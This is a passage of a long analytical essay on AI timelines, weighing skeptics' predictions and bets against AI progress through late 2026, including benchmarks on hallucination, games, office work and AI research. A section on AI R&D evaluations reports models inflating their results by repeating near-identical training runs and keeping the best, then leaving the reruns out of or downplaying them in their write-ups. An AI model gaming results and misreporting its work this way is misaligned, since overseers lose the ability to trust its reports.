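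Trial and error can teach models to combine known skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after ordinary training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, likewise found that models learned to build arithmetic expressions with structures they had not practiced. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models got much better at separate mathematical skills but often couldn't combine them, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

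These experiments used small models and far less training than the leading companies can afford, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. The distinction between new and existing abilities is also less clear in long problems. Suppose a solution needs 100 correct steps and a base model gets each right half the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about one in 10^30, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises the rate to 99% per step, the chance rises to about 37%. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but it needed the training to solve the whole problem in practice.

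If reasoning training only draws out abilities the model already has, as skeptics who cite Yue's result argue, then next-token prediction had already put correct solutions to hard problems within the model's reach. That would undermine premise 2, the claim that language models fail because of their design, more than if reasoning training had added new abilities.

### Why the missing piece came quickly

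The skeptics can fairly say that more pretraining alone was not enough and that companies needed another method. Under the wider meanings of scaling, premise 2 fails for the abilities that reasoning models gained. The other method's quick arrival matters more for timelines. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o1-preview 18 months later. ARC Prize found that o1-preview only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, on Chollet's puzzles and took about ten times as long. The jump to o3 came three months after o1-preview, and less than three years after Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

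Researchers had known about search and learning by trial and error since the last century, so one could object that the piece took decades. The delay is understandable, though, because a model that never solves a problem gets no training signal from its attempts. Trial and error was therefore of little use for hard mathematics until pretraining had produced models that sometimes succeeded. Large companies with plenty of computing power then had every reason to try it.

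A skeptic can reply that this gap was unusually easy to close, because programs and mathematical answers are easy to check and a suitable method was already known. The next missing piece may have neither advantage, and one quick success is a small sample. These are good reasons not to assume that every gap will close in two years. But to support a long timeline, a skeptic would have to show that no existing idea is likely to fill the gap that remains. Showing that something beyond pretraining is needed is not enough, because that was also true in 2022 and the missing piece arrived soon afterward.

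## Whether the skeptics' predictions could be proved wrong

Skeptics have sometimes predicted which abilities AI would continue to lack and for how long, and the dates for several of those predictions have now passed. A prediction can be proved wrong only if people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether it came true. That usually requires specifying a task, a threshold for success, a date, a class of system and a judge.

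The claim "Language models don't understand novels" is specific about the type of system but only loosely defines the task. A testable version would be that at the end of 2027, no single language model will be able to read a newly published novel and correctly answer 90 out of 100 questions about it, with three literature teachers marking the answers.

A prediction that no language model will ever do something doesn't need a date, because it is proved wrong as soon as one does it. LeCun's prediction about an object on a table failed this way. A prediction that something will happen can be proved wrong only if it has a date, since otherwise its author can always say it hasn't happened yet.

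| Prediction | Task | Threshold | Date | System | Judge | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: no language model will learn that an object moves with its table | Clear | None | Never | Models trained on text | None | Failed within a year |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may be approaching a wall | Vague | None | None | Deep learning | None | Impossible to settle |
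| Marcus, 2022: AI will manage at most two of five tasks | Fairly clear | Three of five | 2029 | One system (added in 2024) | None | Open |
| Chollet, until 2024: enlarging language models won't get them far above zero on ARC-AGI-1 | Clear | Rough | None | Language models | Automatic marking | Held for pretraining, failed for reasoning models |
| Marcus, 2024: seven predictions for the year | Mixed | Mostly missing | End of 2024 | Any AI | None | Disputed |
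| Marcus, 2024: AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks | Fairly clear | Eight of ten | End of 2027 | Not ten separate systems | Agreed panel | Open |
| Marcus, 2025: no system will do more than four of those ten | Fairly clear | Five of ten | End of 2025 | One system | None | Held |
| LeCun, 2025: language models will be largely obsolete | Vague | None | About 2030 | Language models, narrowly defined | None | Open |
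| Chollet: general intelligence will arrive | Broad | None | Early 2030s | Any AI | None | Open |

### Marcus's wall and his yearly lists

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, he later summarized it as six claims. Scale was not everything. Nobody had a serious solution to compositionality, the problem of understanding a whole in terms of its parts. Hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, were not going away. Reliability would remain a problem. So would factual accuracy, which was unlikely to be solved soon. Language models would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm.

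None of the six claims contains a number, and the closest any comes to a date is "soon". The claim about hallucinations would still hold if models went from inventing a fact in one answer out of ten to one out of ten thousand, since they would still hallucinate. The claim about scale has held up if "scale" means pretraining alone. Marcus's famous title is bolder than his argument, which he says was that deep learning *might* be approaching a wall.

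In March 2024, Marcus made seven predictions for the end of that year: seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no massive advance ("no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5"), price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations, modest lasting adoption by businesses, and modest profits. At the end of the year, he judged all seven to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3.

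Marcus then asked Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka judged whether each prediction or its opposite better described the year, and scored the predictions at about 3.25 out of 7. He gave full marks to the predictions about price wars and hallucinations, and none to those about adoption and the absence of a massive advance.

They disagreed most sharply about the last prediction, "no massive advance." Habryka thought reasoning models were the biggest advance in years. Marcus called the scoring uncharitable and replied that he had named GPT-5 as his yardstick and it had not appeared. He deserves more credit for this than Habryka gave him, because in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving that year at 76%. But o3 would have badly surprised someone who read the prediction as a forecast about AI rather than about whether OpenAI would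 release a model called GPT-5.

For 2025 Marcus sorted 25 predictions by how confident he was. Many of the high-confidence ones were that something already happening would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, reasoning errors and rising power consumption. The one with the clearest threshold was that no single system would do more than four of ten tasks he had just made a bet about. Taylor marked it correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of forecasts. Marcus also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it had done so at a valuation of over $150 billion.

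### Five tasks for Musk and ten for Brundage

The ten tasks grew out of an older offer. In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and later founded xAI, said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on
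- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win the bet if AI managed three of them. Fortune (2022) reported the terms. Other people soon added money, raising the stakes to $500,000, but Musk never answered.

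In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three. That is a sensible condition for a test of generality, but he added it two years after making the offer. He also named no judge and didn't say whether "in 2029" meant the start or end of the year. The prediction market Manifold had to settle such questions when it listed the task about proofs. It chose the end of 2029 and a threshold of 75% of the mathematical proofs posted that year on the main preprint site, though Marcus's wording, "arbitrary proofs", suggests a threshold closer to 100%. Traders put the chance of success on Manifold's terms at 83%.

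In December 2024 Marcus found someone willing to bet: Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, where he was senior adviser for AGI readiness. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they dropped the cooking task to leave out robotics and added six others. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by judges they both accept. Both agreed that this would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

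If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. With *p* as Brundage's chance of winning, the bet favors him only if

2,000 × *p* > 20,000 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above about 91%. Brundage was therefore declaring great confidence, while Marcus could have accepted these odds even if he had expected to lose. (They also promised to donate the money whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities.)

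The table shows the status of each task. The judges have not ruled on any of them, and several have little evidence that fits the bet's terms.

| Task | Level | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new movie, with its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adult | Perhaps done by the end of 2025, according to Taylor |
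| Write brief biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear, because even rare inventions count |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Done for the small games of ARC-AGI-3, unclear for large commercial ones |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Expert | Unclear, because even rare inventions count |
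| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Agents finish day-long software tasks, but "bug-free" is a stricter standard |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction | Exceptional | Not done, according to Marcus |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Exceptional | No sign of success |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries almost unaided | Exceptional | Arguable, because of the results in mathematics |
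| Turn published proofs into computer-checkable form | Exceptional | Close, since AI has done this for several major new proofs |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote on September 2 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That is defensible if a task counts only once somebody has shown reliable success on the exact terms, but it leaves out AI's progress on several tasks. A generous judge could already award four: novels, games, proofs and discoveries. Brundage would then still need movies, obituaries, legal briefs and code, or prize-winning writing in place of one or two of those.

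The entry for discoveries changed most after Marcus wrote. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof six days later. Three days after that, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) helped to launch in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They criticized AI companies but acknowledged that language models could now solve major open problems across much of mathematics.

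Brundage could still have trouble claiming this task. He and Marcus wanted each task to be feasible with about a million dollars of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. The Navier–Stokes search cost several million dollars, and the Riemann proof had months of guidance from an expert. OpenAI's 372 smaller results were cheap and needed little help, but few people would call any of them a paradigm shift. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for them but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate. He wrote that the new system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever".

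The task about proofs has become easier since the bet began. After Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about its structure, Davis agreed to restrict the test to 20 papers whose background is already in formal libraries or can be covered with limited extra reading. The AI has to get all 20 right. A mismatch with the written proof, like the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, could count as a failure.

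Because the threshold is eight tasks, the bet also tests for more than ordinary human ability. An AI that did all four tasks for ordinary adults and both for experts would have six, so Brundage would still need it to do two of the four that he and Marcus reserve for the most capable people. Forecasters took this into account. Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The same page links to a forecast of 96% that AI will achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030, which implies that forecasters would have expected Marcus to lose to Musk.

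### The image bet that Alexander won twice

Scott Alexander's bet with a reader had all five parts from the start, but he still misjudged it. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a raven, a key and a woman in a library, but it often combined them wrongly. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence.

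They bet $100 on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts had at least one picture that was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so he had substituted robots, and he counted a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted one prompt out of five, objecting that the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

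Other people were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) records a 90% forecast that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. DALL-E 3 got two prompts right, one fewer than it needed. Surge AI reported that nine of the model's ten pictures of a cat in a top hat were correct, but only two of its ten pictures of a farmer were.

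The farmers show how lenient the threshold was. A model that draws a scene correctly with probability *p* gets at least one good picture in ten with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

For a model that is right only 20% of the time, this comes to 89%.

On the final day, ChatGPT's image generator got all five prompts right on the first attempt. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Gwern ruled he had clearly won. Alexander's opponents had thought the problem would need a new paradigm, but ordinary progress solved it in three years.

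In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but called it "stupid", because the prompts had been public for three years and developers can train a model on any known problem. He asked the same generator for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found that the model couldn't quite manage a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper, and a raven holding a key.

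Marcus is right that success on five published prompts can't show mastery of compositionality. A better bet would have used new prompts of the same kind, written on the day of the test. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. He doesn't define "easy", but he mentions finding, in under an hour, half a dozen failures that a teenager could recognize. That would be a fair test if a neutral person did the searching.

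In March 2025, Litt made a more ambitious bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who bet that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded, more than three years early. Besiroglu had himself once bet on slow progress, when he and Matthew Barnett offered even odds that no more than one of several milestones, such as a score above 80% on every subject in a broad exam for language models, would be reached by the start of 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows that traders later gave them an 8% chance of winning.

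### 2,218 claims scored by AI

Bets cover only a small part of what Marcus has written. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used AI to extract 2,218 claims from 474 of his posts and score each one against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Claude and ChatGPT analyzed the posts separately, and their results were then reconciled. The models judged 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations to be supported, and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble to be contradicted. His specific technical criticisms did best, while his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall did badly.

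The method has serious problems, several of which davegoldblatt admitted in a Hacker News discussion that Frontpage reproduces. No human checked the verdicts. The main figures come from Claude's scores, which include no sources or reasons, so readers can't see why a claim passed. Using one language model to judge claims about others is also somewhat circular.

Human checkers wouldn't fix the choice of claims, however. One commenter found entries such as "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand", which is a true remark about a faulty picture, not a prediction. Repetition also skews the totals. Someone who writes in 50 posts that models still make mistakes, and in one post that they will never solve an open problem in mathematics, gets 50 out of 51 right, even though the one mistake matters more for timelines than the other 50 claims combined. The dataset is useful for finding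 out what Marcus said and when, but its totals are weak evidence of whether his argument for a long wait is sound.

### The skeptics' own timelines

Marcus's predictions about 2025, 2027 and 2029 don't amount to a long timeline, since all of them could come true and AGI could still arrive in 2030. In 2022 he wrote that seven years might well be too short to invent the missing tools and get them into products. His later bets were on nearer dates, so 2029 is still the furthest date he has bet on. The minimum wait his bets imply has shrunk from seven years to three because time has passed.

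LeCun told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. He also thinks language models will be largely obsolete within five years except for narrower purposes, according to *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the blog Economist Writing Every Day's summary of a 2025 Newsweek interview. He said that nobody would ever reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

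LeCun's forecast that language models will be largely obsolete runs until about 2030, and as of late 2026 there is little sign of it coming true. Even in 2030 it may be hard to judge, because "largely obsolete" could refer to revenue, the number of users or what researchers work on. LeCun also defines language models narrowly. If the leading system in 2030 combines a language model with a planner, he could say that it had replaced language models, while OpenAI could call it an improved language model. His claim about models trained only on text matters little now that the best models also train on images.

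Of the skeptics, Chollet has most clearly shortened his timeline, and he now expects general intelligence around the early 2030s. That hardly counts as a skeptic's timeline anymore, since a group of about 2,000 online forecasters gave even odds in February 2026 of AGI by 2033. He disagrees with the optimists mostly about which method will produce it.

Taylor collected statements from 2025 in which some well-known researchers expected a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said AGI felt about a decade away. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, estimated that AI would be able to learn as well as a person in five to twenty years. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, said that AI able to do any intellectual task was "still decades away or longer". None of these predictions can be proved wrong for years, so the record of the past four years is not direct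 evidence for or against them.

### Optimists and their missed dates

Optimists have missed more deadlines than skeptics have, partly because they set more of them. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the stake to $10 million, but Musk did not respond. During 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

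Musk's forecasts also fail most of the five-part test. "Smarter than any single human" doesn't specify a task, threshold or judge, and by 2025 models were better than nearly everyone at some things and worse than a child at others. Taylor settled on "mostly false" for the 2025 date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked it as missed, along with three others: Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code within months, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true.

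The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so a poor score is unsurprising. Taylor also found that most of the 2025 predictions in her collection had overestimated progress, and noted that people who make striking near-term forecasts tend to expect fast change. Her own error was to underestimate it. In 2023 she doubted that models would handle puzzles like one that required a 20-word sequence with exact patterns of repetition, and she later marked herself wrong because reasoning models had improved faster than she expected. Some optimists have also graded themselves. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites the group's February 2026 estimate that progress was at about 65% of what its scenario *AI 2027* had described.

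Yearly scorecards also favor skeptics because a skeptic can be right in most years without knowing anything about when AGI will arrive. If it arrives in 2032, someone who has said "not this year" every January since 2022 will have been right ten times and wrong once.

It is more informative to ask how far off a forecast was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. This was an unusually clear forecast, and it failed. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0 for a failure:

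(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

Someone who had said 1% would have scored 0.0001, which is far better because lower scores are better. But OpenAI solved one of the problems with a later model on September 8, 2026, a little over eight months after the deadline. Litt's bet gave AI until 2030 to do something that he conceded in 2026, and forecasters had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. In mathematics, then, the cautious forecasts were off by years, more than the rash one, which was off by months. The reverse has been true in other fields, since hospitals still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's date. Fortune (2026) cites an older forecast about mathematics that has held up better, a warning from the Google researcher Christian Szegedy about a coming "supermathematician". In July 2026, Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when polynomial maps can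 be undone, and Kevin Buzzard took this as a sign that language models could eventually reach that level.

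## Failures that remain in late 2026

The newest models still produce confident false statements and do some jobs far worse than their other abilities would suggest. They seldom invent new methods in AI research, and they have only begun to learn from practice after release. Such a weakness supports a long timeline if it is shrinking slowly, results from the type of system rather than from how it is currently trained, and rules out general intelligence while it lasts.

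### False statements

In September 2026 Marcus put "not make stuff up" first among the things that people can usually do and machines still struggle with. More capable models don't necessarily make up less. GPT-5.5 led an index of ten tests of useful work in 2026, yet it was more likely than its competitors to state a wrong answer confidently.

Part of the explanation is how developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then beats admitting ignorance, so training for high scores teaches a model to guess. OpenAI researchers made this argument in 2025. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

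*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

OpenAI's figures show how much training can reduce false answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5, released later in 2025, got about as many right (22%) but only about a third as many wrong (26%), and declined to answer the other 52%. These rates exaggerate how often models err in ordinary use, because the test's questions were chosen because earlier OpenAI models had answered them wrongly. That choice also lowered the older models' scores, so the test is a poor guide to progress since 2023.

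A skeptic can reply that guessing explains only why a model hides its uncertainty. The model's design still gives it no separate store of facts to check a sentence against. Web search provides one, though a model can misreport what it finds. People misremember things too, so general intelligence can't require never making a false statement. It does require a fair sense of when one is unsure, because an employer who has to check every sentence saves little by using the model.

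### Uneven ability

GPT-6 Astra works out Chollet's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but it plays StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game from 1998, like a beginner. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* reports 171 matches between models, and the others all played like beginners too. The game runs in real time, but older models played as if they were taking turns, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models made this mistake less often. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra won all 18 of its matches but managed only about 13 actions a minute.

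This is a weakness of large general models rather than of neural networks in general. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a network trained only for the game's sequel, outranked 99.8% of active human players in 2019. General models have improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a card game that waits for the player to move. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the leading models could barely beat the game a few months before October, but by October they won over 90% of the time at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, they won at most 20% of the time.

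Models also perform unevenly on office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65% on average. In February, a colleague had tested AI on a smaller set of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the best model passed only 10.8% of attempts.

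The tax result looks much worse partly because of the marking. An attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. Suppose a job has 20 equally important requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting at least 19 is

0.82^20 + 20 × 0.82^19 × 0.18 ≈ 10%

A client who needs a correct tax return cares about the 10%, but the 82% says more about how far the model is from doing the job. (Surge AI also sells training data to AI companies, so it benefits from showing them what their models can't do.)

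Skeptics can take this unevenness as a sign that models acquire skills one by one as companies train for them, which a general system wouldn't need. Critics of the skeptics' argument answer that if a gap closes within months, the reason it closes matters little to a timeline. By the usual definition, a system that fails at ordinary tax work isn't yet AGI, but uneven systems can already be worth a lot. Epoch AI, reviewing a forecasting survey, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful only as fast as people with long ones do. Revenue is some evidence that they become useful faster than that. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together bringing in $30.4 billion a year, while the typical forecaster in the survey had expected $16 billion.

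### Inventing new methods

Invention matters most for premise 4, the claim that a replacement for today's language models is far off. If AI could invent better AI, it might find the ideas that skeptics think are missing without needing people to find them first.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this with a training method that researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the researchers' paper each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain from the researchers' method, but its method slowed training, and for the same training time it achieved 15%. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

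Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns.

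Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the published method's results even though they had probably seen the method in training. Part of the weakness is therefore in carrying out an idea rather than coming up with one. The test covers only one invention so far.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less clearly defined task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each. The papers' authors reviewed the results and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance.

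The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. They then rejected their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer that the agents could consult never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work and had their own answers to compare it with, but bias can't easily explain scores that low.

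The models look better in Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), *TasteVal*, which separates the choice of experiments from the programming. A model or a human expert chose each experiment, and the same AI agent always carried it out. On eight research tasks with numerical scores, Claude Opus 5.5 used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has been doubling about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results only every 14.6 months.

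Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either; 72% combined known components, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. Failing to invent a component on a task of this size therefore doesn't distinguish models from experts.

The models did depend on having a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Such dependence would help explain why agents did so badly on the open questions in Kirgis's experiment.

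People do sometimes come up with something deeper. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters, which cut the record time in a public training contest by 21% in 2024. It also describes an AI-written program for graphics chips that beat the best human version by more than 15%. The experts who set that task said the program's strategy was similar to the best human one "but executed better".

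The most recent figures, from December 2026, are in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), which measures how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score a model closes on 45 research tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% on average, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. The best possible score is a theoretical limit, such as zero errors, so 29.7% doesn't mean 29.7% of what a person could do.

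Skeptics and critics draw different conclusions about speed. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of Kirgis's coauthors argue that the slowest part of research sets the pace. If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast and people do the other half at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

The critics can cite METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The skeptics' calculation also gives roughly a doubling, so this estimate can't settle the dispute. The next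 estimate may not settle it either, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November. Anthropic describes a smaller human role, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But Anthropic also says that Claude handles the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and skeptics argue that AGI needs such a shift.

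Language models can sometimes invent: OpenAI's agents found a step in the Navier–Stokes problem that experts had sought and missed. A mathematician or a proof checker can tell whether each step of a proof works, while a training experiment takes hours and gives noisy results. The models' weakness in AI research may therefore come more from poor feedback than from the kind of system they are, and if so, better training could reduce it. Most people also lack a gift for new methods, so an AI could match people in general without one. The weakness supports long timelines mainly because people must still do part of the search for missing ideas.

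### Learning from experience

LeCun estimates that a large language model trains on about 30 trillion words. A 13-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million, which is 300,000 times fewer. This comparison overstates the child's advantage, because the child has also learned from 13 years of seeing and handling things, and the model has read about thousands of subjects the child has never heard of. For most jobs, the amount of practice a finished model needs to learn one new skill matters more than this ratio.

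Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game. The part of the game used in the test takes a person two to four hours to play. Models play it 10 or 30 times, can keep notes, and know that only the last fifth of the games count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that they did not improve. They kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the best deck can score about twice as much as the worst. With a strategy guide from an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Epoch AI took the result as evidence that models remain limited by what they trained on, but thought focused training could probably improve their play.

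In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Ou has since found, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so the weakness had largely disappeared on this game about five months after Epoch AI first reported it.

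Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Most students stopped taking the largest immediate gain and began to plan ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on a measure of how they played. Four AI agents designed to improve themselves improved only briefly. They reflected on their games but couldn't turn those reflections into lasting changes in play.

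What agents learn may also fail to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports on a study in which language models rewrote the software that agents use to play Chollet's games. The changes helped on the games used for development. The average gain on unfamiliar games was 2.8 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4.

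In the board game, a model learns by adding to its notes, and its parameters do not change. Developers can keep adjusting the parameters after release, but training on new material tends to damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Facts learned through training are also harder for a model to use than facts in its prompt, as the reversal curse showed. A skeptic can argue that notes will never be enough, because much of what an experienced nurse or negotiator knows is hard to write down. The critic replies that companies release a better model every few months and can train it on what earlier ones did at work, so learning continues from one model to the next even if no single model keeps learning after release.

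General intelligence requires some way of learning on the job, since the usual definition includes the ability to learn nearly any mental task, but the learning doesn't have to take place in the parameters. In 2025 Sutskever thought it would take five to twenty years for AI to learn as well as a person. The board game result suggests that even five years may be too long, but ten games add up to only 20 to 40 hours of human play, about a week of work. A more informative test would follow one model through several months in the same job and compare its progress with a new employee's.
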